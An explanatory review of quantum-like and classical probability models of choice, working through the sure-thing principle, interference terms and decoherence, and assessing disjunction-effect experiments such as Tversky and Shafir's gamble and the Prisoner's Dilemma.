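# Quantum-like and classical probability models of decision-making, and the role of decoherence

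## What do classical and quantum-like models of choice assume?

A quantum-like model describes judgment or choice using the probability rules of quantum theory and makes no claim about quantum physics in the brain. Psychologists, physicists and mathematicians have built such models since the 1990s, in a field now usually called quantum cognition. Huang, Epping and colleagues (2025) write in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* that the field borrows the rules for assigning probabilities to events "from quantum mechanics, without the physics".

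Researchers borrowed the mathematics of quantum theory to explain some puzzling experimental results. People's answers to two survey questions can depend on which question comes first. In some studies, fewer people take an action when an outcome is unknown than when they know the outcome, whichever it is. Neither pattern fits the simplest models built on classical probability, the theory behind ordinary statistics. Quantum-like models fit both by adding an interference term, which raises or lowers a probability relative to its classical value. But many human choices show no sign of interference, so the models also need to explain how it disappears. The usual candidate is decoherence, a process from physics in which contact with an environment removes interference and leaves classical probabilities.

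Judging that account requires understanding both the classical and the quantum-like rules. Two classical rules matter here, and researchers have often confused them.

### The sure-thing principle and the law of total probability

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant to how attractive the purchase is. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. *The sure-thing principle* (Savage, 1988), a reprint of that passage, states the general rule that if a person would not prefer option f to option g on learning that an event occurs, or on learning that it does not occur, then that person does not prefer f to g now. If the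 person would also definitely prefer g in one of the two cases, and does not consider that case virtually impossible, then the person definitely prefers g now.

The sure-thing principle is a rule about one person's preferences and contains no probabilities. Savage never made it a formal axiom. According to Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), *The Sure-Thing Principle*, he thought it would introduce undefined terms about knowledge and possibility, and used it informally to motivate two postulates. One is that when two options lead to the same result outside some event, that shared result makes no difference to which option a person prefers. The other is that a preference between two fixed outcomes stays the same whichever event the outcomes depend on. Probabilities enter only afterwards, when Savage shows that a person who satisfies the whole list of postulates chooses as if maximising expected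 utility under some probability distribution.

The law of total probability is a theorem. For any two events A and B within one probability distribution,

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not-A) × P(B|not-A),

where P(B|A) is the probability of B given A. If half of all days are wet, and a commuter carries an umbrella on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, then the commuter carries it on 50% of days. The right-hand side is a weighted average, so P(B) can never lie below both conditional probabilities or above both. Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, trace the law to three assumptions. Events combine by ordinary logic, so that B splits exactly into "B and A" and "B and not-A"; the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up; and P(B|A) is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A.

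Many authors treat the law of total probability and the sure-thing principle as the same rule. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* (Widdows, Rani and Pothos, 2023) presents the law as the principle "in mathematical terms". *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2011) concludes that people who break the principle fail to follow classical probability. *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* (Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, 2025) refutes the claim that the two are the same, using an example with two invented populations. The people in that example face a gamble, but Savage's example of a purchase works equally well.

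| Who | Buys on hearing that the Republican will win | Buys on hearing that the Democrat will win | Buys without any news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective buyers, one half | yes | no | no |
| Selective buyers, other half | no | yes | no |
| **Selective buyers, whole group** | **50%** | **50%** | **0%** |
| Contrary buyers, one half | yes | yes | no |
| Contrary buyers, other half | no | no | yes |
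| **Contrary buyers, whole group** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

No selective buyer breaks the sure-thing principle, because each one's choice depends on which news they get. Yet the share who buy falls from 50% to 0% when they have no news. Every contrary buyer breaks the principle, but the group percentages stay the same.

The selective buyers satisfy the law of total probability, even though 0% is not an average of 50% and 50%. The law applies within a single distribution, and the table contains two, because giving people the news changes their situation. Whichever candidate wins, 50% of selective buyers with news and 0% of those without it buy, so the overall shares are also 50% and 0%, as the law requires. The selective buyers do violate a further assumption, that the share who buy without news must equal the weighted average of the shares who buy with it. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens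 point out that this assumption follows neither from probability theory nor from the sure-thing principle.

The argument is mathematically sound, and at least one leading advocate of quantum-like models accepts its main point. Dzhafarov and Kon argue in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables* that no experiment can contradict classical probability, any more than an experiment could contradict set theory. They report an April 2018 message from the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer, who explained that when he and his colleagues write of violations, they mean that an event's probability can depend on which other events an experimenter records with it, not that the formula itself fails. Classical probability alone does not determine how the probabilities in two such situations are related. A quantum-like model does specify the relation, though it includes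 an adjustable number.

### The quantum-like rules in a two-way choice

Suppose that Savage's businessman has not made up his mind about the election. A quantum-like model represents his state of mind by a state vector, an arrow of length one. Two directions at right angles stand for the two definite expectations: R for a Republican win and D for a Democratic one. An arrow lying along R describes a man who firmly expects the Republican. The undecided businessman's arrow points halfway between:

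ψ = √0.5 R + √0.5 D.

Physicists call such a combination a superposition.

To find the probability that he answers "the Republican" when asked who will win, the modeller projects the arrow onto the R direction by dropping a perpendicular from its tip to that line. The projection has length √0.5, about 0.71. Under the Born rule, the probability is the square of this length, 0.5. Answering changes the state. Once he has said "the Republican", his arrow lies along R, so he is certain to give the same answer if asked again immediately.

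The question of whether he will buy has its own pair of perpendicular directions, tilted relative to the first pair. Let them be

buy = 0.8 R + 0.6 D and not-buy = 0.6 R − 0.8 D.

A man whose arrow lies along R buys with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and one whose arrow lies along D buys with probability 0.6² = 0.36. For the undecided businessman, the projection onto the buy direction has length 0.8 × √0.5 + 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.99, so he buys with probability 0.98 if nobody asks him about the election. If somebody does ask, his arrow moves to R or D with equal probability, and his chance of buying falls to the average of 0.64 and 0.36, which is 0.50.

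Questions with tilted directions like these are incompatible, meaning that answering one changes the probabilities for the other. The order of the questions also matters. When the election question comes first, the probability of "the Republican" followed by "buy" is 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. When the purchase question comes first, the probability of the same pair of answers is 0.98 × 0.64, or about 0.63. The operators that carry out the two projections do not commute, which means that applying them in different orders gives different results. The classical rules apply to any pair of questions whose operators commute.

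The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the rules. Because the example has only two dimensions, the probabilities of buying given R and given D must add up to one, so the model cannot describe the man in Savage's story, who would buy in either event. Modellers remove this restriction by representing each expectation as a plane or a larger space instead of a line, while keeping the same rules.

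### Where the interference term comes from

The gap between 0.98 and 0.50 has a general formula, and it takes three steps to derive. Let A be the projection for "yes" to one question, A′ the projection for "no" to that question, and B the projection for "yes" to another. Any state vector is the sum of its two parts:

ψ = Aψ + A′ψ.

Projecting both sides with B gives

Bψ = BAψ + BA′ψ.

The Born rule calls for the squared length of the left-hand side. Squaring a sum produces the two squares and a cross term, just as (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy. The squared length of BAψ is the probability of "yes" to A and then "yes" to B, which is P(A) × P(B|A), and the other square works the same way. The result is

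P(B) = P(A)P(B|A) + P(A′)P(B|A′) + 2 √[P(A)P(B|A)] √[P(A′)P(B|A′)] cos Δ.

The first two terms are the classical weighted average, and the last is the interference term. Blutner and beim Graben reach the same formula by expanding the operator B, and show that the interference term vanishes when A and B commute. For the businessman, the average is 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50, and the interference term is 2 × √0.32 × √0.18 × cos Δ = 0.48 cos Δ. His state has cos Δ = 1, so the total is 0.98.

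The angle Δ, called the phase, measures how much the two routes to "buy" reinforce or cancel each other. Quantum theory allows the coefficients in a state vector to be complex numbers, so the phase can take any value. Reversing the sign of the D part of the businessman's state changes cos Δ to −1 and lowers his probability of buying from 0.98 to 0.02, but he is still equally likely to give either answer about the election. When Δ is 120 degrees, the probability of buying is 0.26, and at 90 degrees the interference term is zero. Interference changes the probability of not buying by the opposite amount, so the two probabilities still sum to one.

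In this formula, P(B|A) is the probability of buying after the businessman has answered the election question or reached the corresponding state in some other way, such as by hearing the result. P(B), on the left, is the probability of buying when neither has happened. The formula therefore compares two situations, as the table of buyers did, and offers a rule for getting from one to the other. How much it explains depends on where the phase comes from, because with a single choice and three observed percentages, a researcher can usually find a phase that makes the formula fit. Blutner and beim Graben, who favour the quantum-like approach, concede that parameters of this kind can be fitted to data without explaining them.

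### Superpositions, mixtures and the density matrix

An evenly balanced superposition differs from ordinary uncertainty. Drawing one person at random from a crowd in which half firmly expect the Republican and half firmly expect the Democrat gives a classical mixture. An observer who asks only about the election cannot tell this crowd from a crowd of undecided businessmen, because both give 50% for each candidate, but asking about buying can distinguish them. Each person in the mixture already has an arrow along R or along D, so the chance of a purchase is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.50, with no interference.

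The density matrix puts both cases in one format. It is a table describing a state, and for the businessman it has two rows and two columns, labelled R and D. The diagonal entries are the ordinary probabilities of the two expectations. The off-diagonal entries, known as coherences, record the relation between the R part and the D part of the state. For a state vector with real coefficients, each coherence is simply the product of the two coefficients, here √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. (With complex coefficients the two coherences are conjugates of each other.) In a mixture of people with firm expectations, both coherences are zero. For the directions chosen above, the probability of buying works out as

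0.64 × (R diagonal entry) + 0.36 × (D diagonal entry) + 0.96 × (real part of the coherence).

| | Superposition | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal entries | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Off-diagonal entries | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Probability of answering "the Republican" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of buying | 0.98 | 0.50 |

An intermediate coherence of 0.25, with the same diagonal, gives a 0.74 chance of buying. Decoherence here means any process that shrinks the off-diagonal entries.

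Coherence depends on the decision basis, the set of mutually exclusive alternatives that label the table's rows and columns. If the labels were ψ itself and the direction perpendicular to it, the table for the superposition would have a 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else, so the state would have no coherence in that basis. A statement that a state has lost coherence is therefore incomplete unless it names the decision basis.

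The mathematics also does not determine which kind of state should represent a person who does not know something. Blutner and beim Graben treat a student who has not heard an exam result as being in a superposition-like state, with interference between passing and failing. But when they model people betting on an urn with an unknown number of green balls, they average over the possible numbers, as one would for a mixture. Each choice may be reasonable, but it is a psychological assumption that the modeller adds to the formalism.

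### Brains, descriptions and classical rivals

Discussions of "quantum" minds conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that the brain uses quantum physics, but quantum-like models do not depend on this claim. In *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?*, Busemeyer and Zheng Wang write that their research "is not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer". Widdows and colleagues compare using these models to economists using calculus, although nobody can trade infinitesimal amounts of money. There is also a mathematical reason to separate the models from quantum physics. Blutner and beim Graben cite a 2009 proof by beim Graben and Harald Atmanspacher that an entirely classical system can have incompatible properties when the available measurements are too coarse to distinguish some of its states. Scalp recordings of brain activity are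 coarse in this way.

Whether quantum mathematics describes choices well is an empirical question, and the answer can differ from one choice to another. A good fit is weak evidence for a model if the phase could be freely adjusted to match the data. A prediction that the model makes whatever values its parameters take is a stronger test, and the best-known one concerns the order of survey questions.

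Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove that essentially any data from a sequence of decisions fit some classical model. They describe each question with an instrument, a rule that gives both the probability of each answer and the state of mind after that answer. Advocates of quantum-like models usually attack Bayesian models, which are classical models in which answering leaves the state unchanged. Those models cannot produce order effects or interference, but the proof also covers classical models in which answering can change the state. To rule out all classical models, Tull and Ozawa argue, researchers would need decisions that people make jointly, with answers that violate a Bell inequality, a limit on the correlations that classical models allow.

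A simple classical instrument can also describe the businessman. It has three possible states of mind: undecided, expecting the Republican and expecting the Democrat. He buys with probability 0.98, 0.64 and 0.36 respectively. He starts undecided, and the election question moves him to either of the other two states with equal probability. This reproduces the 0.98 without the question and the 0.50 after it, and a couple of extra states would handle the reverse order. The 0.98 is put in by hand here, whereas in the quantum-like model it follows from the geometry, but that model's phase is also put in by hand. For a single choice, the two models are therefore about equally arbitrary. The quantum-like model has an advantage if the same state and the same few directions also predict answers to many other questions, because the classical instrument would need a new number for each.

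### Who works on quantum-like models

Ideas passed between psychology and quantum theory long before anyone modelled choices this way. Blutner and beim Graben, drawing on the historian Max Jammer, note that the physicist Niels Bohr knew William James's writings and took from them the idea of complementarity, which James had applied to split consciousness. In their 2022 review *Quantum Cognition*, Emmanuel Pothos and Busemeyer trace the modern field to papers by Diederik Aerts and Sven Aerts in 1995, Robert Bordley in 1998, Andrei Khrennikov in 1999 and Atmanspacher and colleagues in 2002. Applications to experimental data became common only after the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* devoted a special issue to the subject in 2009.

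Several groups use related mathematics for different aims. Busemeyer, at Indiana University, and Pothos, at City, University of London, come from experimental psychology and tend to compare quantum-like models with rival models on the same data. The standard textbook is Busemeyer and Bruza's *Quantum models of cognition and decision* (second edition, 2025; first edition, 2012). In Brussels, Diederik Aerts and colleagues apply quantum structures to concepts as well as decisions. Their overview, *Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018), extends the approach to the Ellsberg and Machina paradoxes, two classic problems for expected utility theory. In Yukalov and Sornette's decision theory, the probability of a choice is the sum of a term set by utility and an interference term, which they call the attraction factor.

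Khrennikov, Masanari Asano and their co-workers have done the most to bring decoherence into models of decision-making. They treat the state of mind as an open system that interacts with an environment of memories, information and other mental processes, and they describe reaching a decision as the loss of coherence through that interaction. *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making* (2026) continues this line of work by applying physicists' equations for open quantum systems to decisions.

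## What have experiments on the disjunction effect found?

The disjunction effect is the finding that fewer people take an action when they don't know an outcome than when they know it, whichever outcome it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir introduced the term in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), where they tested Savage's sure-thing principle, most famously with a gamble.

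### The two-stage gamble

Tversky and Shafir asked 98 students to imagine that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and to decide whether to play it again. In one version they had won the first round, in another they had lost it, and in a third they would learn the result only after deciding. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) explains that every student saw the winning version first, the losing version a week later and the unknown version ten days after that, among similar problems that hid the connection between the versions. After a win, 69% chose to play again, compared with 59% after a loss and only 36% when the result was unknown.

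The unknown version always came last, so acceptance might have fallen because the students had changed their minds over two and a half weeks. A second experiment makes that unlikely. Tversky and Shafir gave each version to a separate group of 71 people, and *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020) reports that 69% accepted after a win, 57% after a loss and 38% when the outcome was unknown.

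Only the first experiment shows how the same individuals chose in all three versions. Forty of the 98 students accepted after both a win and a loss, and 26 of those 40 declined when they did not know the result. Another four declined after both a win and a loss but accepted when they did not know the result. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens therefore count 30 students who broke the sure-thing principle.

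Broekaert and colleagues object to inferring people's fixed preferences from that count, because each answer is partly a matter of chance. If the students had answered the three questions independently, each accepting with the group's probabilities, about 26% (0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64) would be expected to accept, accept and then decline. That is 26 of the 98 students, and four would be expected to show the opposite pattern. The observed counts match both figures, which supports the objection: they give no extra evidence of a distinct set of people who reliably break the principle. Chance does not explain why acceptance fell to 36%, however, because random answering would affect all three versions alike.

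Shafir and colleagues explain the fall by people's reasons for playing. Someone who won the first round is $200 ahead and will still be ahead after losing the second, while someone who lost has a chance to recover the $100. Someone who does not know the result lacks a definite reason to play, although one of the two must apply. To test this explanation, the researchers added $400 to both first-round outcomes, so that everyone had won either $600 or $300 and had the same reason to play in both cases. They divided 171 people into three groups and found that uncertainty made no difference. The second gamble was accepted by 69% of those who knew they had won $300, 75% of those who knew they had won $600 and 73% of those who did not know which amount they had won.

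Tversky and Shafir found a similar pattern with a holiday. Three groups of 66 or 67 students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap trip to Hawaii. The trip was bought by 54% of those who knew they had passed and 57% of those who knew they had failed, but only 32% of those still waiting for the result. This problem had a third option, paying $5 to keep the offer open for two days, and 61% of the waiting students took it, about twice the share in the other groups. When 123 other students answered both the "passed" and "failed" versions, two thirds made the same choice in both. Many of the waiting students were therefore probably paying for news that would not have changed their decision, although $5 is a small amount for someone who is unsure how failing would feel.

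### Attempts to repeat the gamble

Kühberger and colleagues (2001) tried to reproduce the gamble result. They tested separate groups with the original stakes, converted into Austrian schillings, and then with smaller stakes. They also had one group answer all three versions. In a real-money condition, students believed they were risking their own cash until the researchers cancelled the debts. Broekaert and colleagues report that none of these experiments produced a significant disjunction effect.

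Lambdin and Burdsal (2007) replied that separate groups cannot test the sure-thing principle, because the principle concerns one person's choices. In their view, only people who accept after both a win and a loss are relevant. They ran their own version of the experiment with 55 people. Broekaert and colleagues list how often each sequence of answers occurred in the experiments where everyone saw all three versions, and the figures below are derived from that list.

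| Experiment | People | Accepted after a win | Accepted after a loss | Accepted when unknown | Declined when unknown, among those who accepted both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% | 26 of 40 |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 35 | 80% | 37% | 43% | 3 of 13 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 64% | 47% | 38% | 9 of 21 |

Kühberger's participants showed no disjunction effect as a group, because their 43% acceptance rate when the result was unknown lies between their rates after a win and after a loss. In Lambdin and Burdsal's experiment, the rate for an unknown result was 38%, slightly below both of the other rates. Twelve of their participants accepted after a loss but declined when the result was unknown, while seven did the reverse, and chance could easily produce such a split. In the original experiment, 38 participants showed the first pattern and 15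 showed the second.

Both later experiments also showed the three versions side by side in random order, whereas Tversky and Shafir had spread theirs over weeks. Tversky and Shafir reported that people obey the sure-thing principle once they become aware of what they would prefer under each outcome, so seeing all the versions together might create that awareness and remove the effect. But this cannot explain Kühberger's failures to find the effect with separate groups, because each person in those groups saw only one version.

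The closest replication is also much larger. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, recruited 890 people through Amazon's online task marketplace and randomly assigned them to see either one version of a problem or all versions. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For the holiday problem, V was 0.30, compared with 0.22 in the original study. For the gamble, it was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.26 in the original. The two designs gave very similar results. In a large gamble study by Broekaert and colleagues, discussed in a later section, the order of the questions and people's attitudes to risk affected the results.

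### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Shafir and Tversky used the game in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Eighty people played a series of games on a computer for real payoffs, facing a different unknown player each time and getting no feedback. Sometimes they learned the other player's move before choosing.

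*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) reports that participants defected in 97% of prisoner's dilemma games when they knew that the opponent had defected, 84% when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and only 63% when they did not know the opponent's move. These are percentages of choices, not participants, because each person played several games. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) reports that 25% of participants defected against both known moves but cooperated when the move was unknown.

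Shafir and colleagues suggest that knowing the other player's move makes the reasons for competing more compelling, because a player's payoff then depends only on their own choice. When the move is unknown, the outcome still depends on both players, and cooperating for the common good can seem more attractive.

The effect has replicated more consistently in this game than in the gamble. Busemeyer and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2006 and found defection rates of 91%, 84% and 66% in the same three conditions, and Busemeyer and colleagues report that Tesař (2020) found the effect again. But its size varies. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists results from seven versions of the game. On average, players defected 82% of the time against a known defector, 77% against a known cooperator and 72% when they did not know the other player's choice. The rate when the choice was unknown was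 below both of the others in only four versions. All the listed rates are close to multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests groups of about 30 players, too few to distinguish small effects from chance.

Several repetitions also do not report individuals' choices. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens point out that the 2006 experiment and Tesař's repetition tested the same people in every condition but analysed only group percentages.

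### Telling people and asking them

In other experiments, people make a judgment instead of being told a fact. Croson (1999) had some players predict their opponent's move before choosing their own, while others only chose. Busemeyer and colleagues report that the cooperation rate was 77.5% among those who only chose and 55% among those who predicted first. In a second game with different payoffs, the rates were 62.5% and 42.5%.

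Telling a player that the opponent has defected provides information, which can be a good reason to choose differently. Asking the player to predict the opponent's choice provides none, so players who already have an opinion about the opponent and act on it should make the same choice whether or not the experimenter asks for that opinion. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens therefore say that their argument about revealed outcomes does not cover guesses.

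Asking players to predict the other player's move also groups them differently than revealing it does. An experimenter who reveals moves can decide at random who hears what, so the players who hear "defected" resemble those who hear "cooperated". Players who make predictions sort themselves into groups, and those who expect cooperation may be more cooperative to begin with. In Croson's two games, the correlations between prediction and action were 0.48 and 0.30.

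A player who predicts that their opponent will defect is also less certain than one who knows it. Nasu and Maruyama criticise the usual classical analysis for treating people who expect defection as if they knew of it, which ignores anyone who is unsure. Some quantum-like models also do this. Tesař's, for example, gives a player who predicts defection the same state of mind as a player who learns of it.

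Asking players for a prediction does allow a simple test that needs neither assumption. Among the players who predict, the overall cooperation rate is automatically the weighted average of the rates for the two predictions. Researchers can compare it with the rate among players who were never asked. Tull and Ozawa call any difference an interference effect, and warn against confusing it with interference between quantum superpositions.

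Such a difference may have an ordinary explanation: a question makes people think about something they would otherwise have neglected. An experiment by Blanco and colleagues (2014), which used a sequential game, fits this explanation. If the first mover defected, both players received 10 units. If the first mover cooperated, that player received 14 units when the second mover also cooperated and 7 when the second mover defected. When the researchers asked and told them nothing, 28% of first movers cooperated. The share was 55% among those who first predicted how many second movers would cooperate, and 57% among those who learned the actual number.

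Making a prediction therefore raised cooperation here, whereas it had lowered it in Croson's games. The payoffs probably explain the reversal, as Blanco and colleagues argued. Defecting always paid more in Croson's games. In the sequential game, cooperating first pays more on average if at least three in seven second movers cooperate, and participants predicted that about half would. In both cases, people who had made a prediction moved towards the choice that paid better. Predicting the number and learning the true number had similar effects, which also suggests that prompting people to think about others can change behaviour about as much as informing them.

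Even a question about a different opponent can affect how often people cooperate. In an experiment by Kvam and colleagues (2014), people first said whether they would promise to cooperate with one computer player, and then played against another. Against players with a cooperative reputation, they cooperated 47% of the time after the promise question and 40% without it. Against players with a reputation for defecting, the rate was 16% either way.

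### Classifying a face before acting

In the most widely used asking experiment, Busemeyer, Zheng Wang and Ariane Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009) showed 26 participants pictures of faces from two invented groups, "good guys" and "bad guys". Narrow faces usually belonged to the bad guys and wide faces to the good guys. On some trials participants classified the face and then decided whether to attack or withdraw, and on others they made only the decision.

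Participants attacked 69% of narrow faces when they only decided and 59% when they classified the face first. The 59% combines a 41% attack rate for faces they called good (17% of narrow faces) with a 63% rate for faces they called bad (83%). The 69% rate without classification is higher than both, although it should lie between them if people silently classify every face before acting. For wide faces, the attack rates were nearly equal, at 39% without classification and 37% with it.

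Wang and Busemeyer (2016) followed this up in three experiments with 721 participants. They added trials on which the experimenter stated the face's group, to compare, within one task, telling participants the group with asking them to classify the face. Whether interference appeared depended on the type of face and the task. These larger experiments confirm that classification can affect a later decision, but they do not support a general ten-point drop.

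### How robust is each finding?

Group percentages can sometimes prove that individuals broke the sure-thing principle, without any analysis of individual answers. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive the condition for this, which they call the disjunction law. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, people cooperated in 3% of games against a known defector and 16% against a known cooperator. They therefore cooperated in one or both of the known cases at most 19% of the time, and defected in both at least 81% of the time. The principle requires them to defect against an unknown move in all of that 81%, but they defected only 63% of the time, so at least 18% of the choices broke the principle. The same calculation for the 2006 repetition gives at least 9%, which is less secure because sampling error could account for part of it.

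The gamble percentages do not prove this. With acceptance rates of 69% and 59% in the two known cases, as few as 28% of the students might have accepted in both. Since 36% accepted in the unknown case, they could have included everyone who accepted in both known cases. The evidence for the gamble effect is therefore individual answers, which look much like chance, and a drop in acceptance that later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce. The effect is one of the most cited of these findings, but it is the least robust.

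The holiday result has replicated well, but it mainly concerns people's willingness to pay for news before deciding. The effect has also appeared repeatedly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though it is often much smaller than in the first experiment. Several experiments also support the claim that asking people for a judgment changes their later choices. The direction of that change depends on the payoffs, and in the face experiments, whether it occurs depends on which face people see. A model that predicts only that some interference will occur therefore explains very little.

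## How do quantum-like models explain the disjunction effect?

Quantum-like models treat a person who does not know an outcome as being in a superposition of two states, one for each possible outcome. The two possibilities interfere, which can make the person less likely to act than if they knew either outcome. This only restates the finding unless the model also explains why the interference is negative and why it is as large as it is.

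### How much interference the gamble needs

In Tversky and Shafir's two-stage gamble, 69% of students played again after a win, 59% after a loss and 36% when they did not know the result. The first round was an even bet, so modellers usually give the "won" and "lost" states equal weight. The classical average is then 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.64, and the interference term has to be 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

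Quantum theory limits how large this interference term can be. Interference raises the probability of one answer by as much as it lowers the probability of the other, so the term must stay within the limits for both. With equal weights, its maximum size is √(0.69 × 0.59), about 0.638, for playing again and √(0.31 × 0.41), about 0.357, for declining. The term's size here, 0.28, is below the smaller limit.

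Solving 0.357 × cos θ = −0.28 gives an interference angle of about 141.8 degrees, the value used in the Brussels group's model. Tull and Ozawa trace this model to a 2009 paper by Diederik Aerts. The model has three dimensions and represents "won" and "lost" as perpendicular vectors, "won or lost" as their equal superposition, and playing again as a projection. It does not include payoffs or the passage of time. According to *Modeling Human Decision-making*, the group's overview, the state describes the situation that people are deciding about, and the participant is a context that changes it. Most other quantum-like models use the state for a person's beliefs. A later paper, *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, treats both the disjunction effect and the Ellsberg paradox as failures of the sure-thing principle.

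Angles from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on how the formula is written. Setting the formula for playing again, 0.638 × cos Δ, equal to the same −0.28 gives an angle of 116 degrees. In either form, the modeller fits the angle to the result, so the fit alone predicts nothing. *Brainwave Phase Stability* cites an earlier finding that seems to meet this objection. The phase was roughly constant, at 107 ± 7 degrees, in all the two-stage gamble experiments examined. A constant phase would let the model predict new results, and a later experiment can be used to test this.

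### The belief-action model

The most widely used model tries to derive the interference from the decision itself. It grew out of *Quantum dynamics of human decision-making* (Busemeyer, Wang and Townsend, 2006), which compares two ways a state of mind might change during a decision. In a Markov model, the standard classical kind, a person is in exactly one state at each moment and jumps between states at random. In the quantum-like model, the state spreads over all the possibilities at once, like a wave. The paper only sketches how this might apply to the disjunction effect, by comparing a player's two possible thoughts about an opponent to two paths that light can take to a detector. The Markov model fitted data on response times better than the quantum-like model did.

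Pothos and Busemeyer (2009), in *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, gave what became the standard version. For the gamble, it has four basic states, each of which combines a belief about the first round with an intended action:

1. believes "won", will play
2. believes "won", will stop
3. believes "lost", will play
4. believes "lost", will stop

The state vector has one entry, called an amplitude, for each possible state, and the square of an amplitude's size is the probability of finding the person in that state.

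Everyone starts with equal amplitudes, (½, ½, ½, ½). News of a win removes the "lost" entries and leaves (√½, √½, 0, 0), while news of a loss leaves (0, 0, √½, √½). Someone who hears nothing stays in the starting state, a superposition equal to √½ times the "won" state plus √½ times the "lost" state.

The person then weighs up the payoffs. Schrödinger's equation, the rule for how quantum states change over time, rotates amplitude from "stop" towards "play" or the other way. A parameter μ, which rises with the advantage of playing, sets the direction and strength. At the moment when this rotation first peaks, the probability of playing is

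½ + μ / (1 + μ²).

With μ = 0.59, the value Pothos and Busemeyer fitted, this comes to 94%, whether or not the person knows the result. There is no interference yet, because the "won" and "lost" parts of the state never mix, so the model gives the plain average of the two known cases when the result is unknown.

The interference comes from a second process, which Pothos and Busemeyer base on cognitive dissonance, people's tendency to bring their beliefs into line with their actions. Someone inclined to play drifts towards believing that they won, and someone inclined to stop drifts towards believing that they lost. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who leans towards cooperating comes to expect cooperation. A second parameter, γ, sets the strength of this drift, which happens while the person weighs the payoffs. The drift allows amplitude that started in a "won" state to reach the same state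 as amplitude that started in a "lost" state, and the two can cancel.

To get the probability of playing, the modeller projects the final state onto the two "play" entries and adds their squared magnitudes. With μ = 0.59 and γ = 1.74, the model gives probabilities of 68% after a win, 58% after a loss and 37% when the result is unknown, compared with 69%, 59% and 36% in the data. It fits three percentages with two adjustable parameters, which is better than choosing an angle to fit a single percentage.

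The fit raises a psychological problem, though, because both processes also run when people know the result. With the fitted values, the equations give a 38% chance that someone who has just learned they won will be in a "believes lost" state by the time they choose. Wishful thinking is plausible about an unseen opponent, but much less so about a result the person has just read.

The model also needs an assumption about when people decide, because its probabilities rise and fall forever. Pothos and Busemeyer assumed that people choose at the first peak, which they put at around two seconds. Letting the decision time vary around that point changed their results for the Prisoner's Dilemma only slightly. *More Causes Less Effect* objects that this kind of evolution never settles on an answer, and suggests equations with decoherence as a remedy. *Quantum stochastic walks on networks for decision-making*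 is one attempt to extend the model in this way.

### Why the matching Markov model fails

Pothos and Busemeyer built a Markov model with the same four states and steps as the quantum model, and a counterpart to each of its processes. The Markov model uses probabilities instead of amplitudes, so the unknown case starts at (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), halfway between the "won" start (½, ½, 0, 0) and the "lost" start (0, 0, ½, ½). Because the probabilities change according to a linear equation, the chance of playing in the unknown case must be the average of the two known chances, for every choice of parameters and every decision time. If the starting weights are unequal, it is a weighted average.

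The quantum-like equation is linear too, so the final amplitudes in the unknown case are a combination of those in the known cases. The models differ at the last step, where squaring the summed amplitudes produces the interference term.

The proof covers Markov models in which the starting state for the unknown case is a mixture of the starting states for the two known cases, but not classical models that give the unknown case a separate starting state, such as Tull and Ozawa's.

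### A limit on what superposition can do

In both the belief-action model and the Brussels model, the two known states are perpendicular, the unknown state is a superposition of them, and the same evolution and projection apply in all three conditions. Together, these features provably limit the size of the disjunction effect.

Let d and c be the states of players who know that the opponent defected or cooperated. The unknown state is ψ = ad + bc. Because d and c are perpendicular, ψ has length one only if |a|² + |b|² = 1. Let U be the evolution and M the projection onto "cooperate". The probabilities of cooperating in the two known cases are p(d) = ‖MUd‖² and p(c) = ‖MUc‖², where the double bars mean length. Since MUψ = aMUd + bMUc, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths,

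√p(ψ) ≤ |a| √p(d) + |b| √p(c).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most √(|a|² + |b|²) × √(p(d) + p(c)), and the first factor is one. Squaring gives

p(ψ) ≤ p(d) + p(c).

The probability of an answer in the unknown case therefore cannot exceed the sum of its probabilities in the two known cases. Adding decoherence to a model does not remove this limit, because the same argument holds when the shared evolution includes noise.

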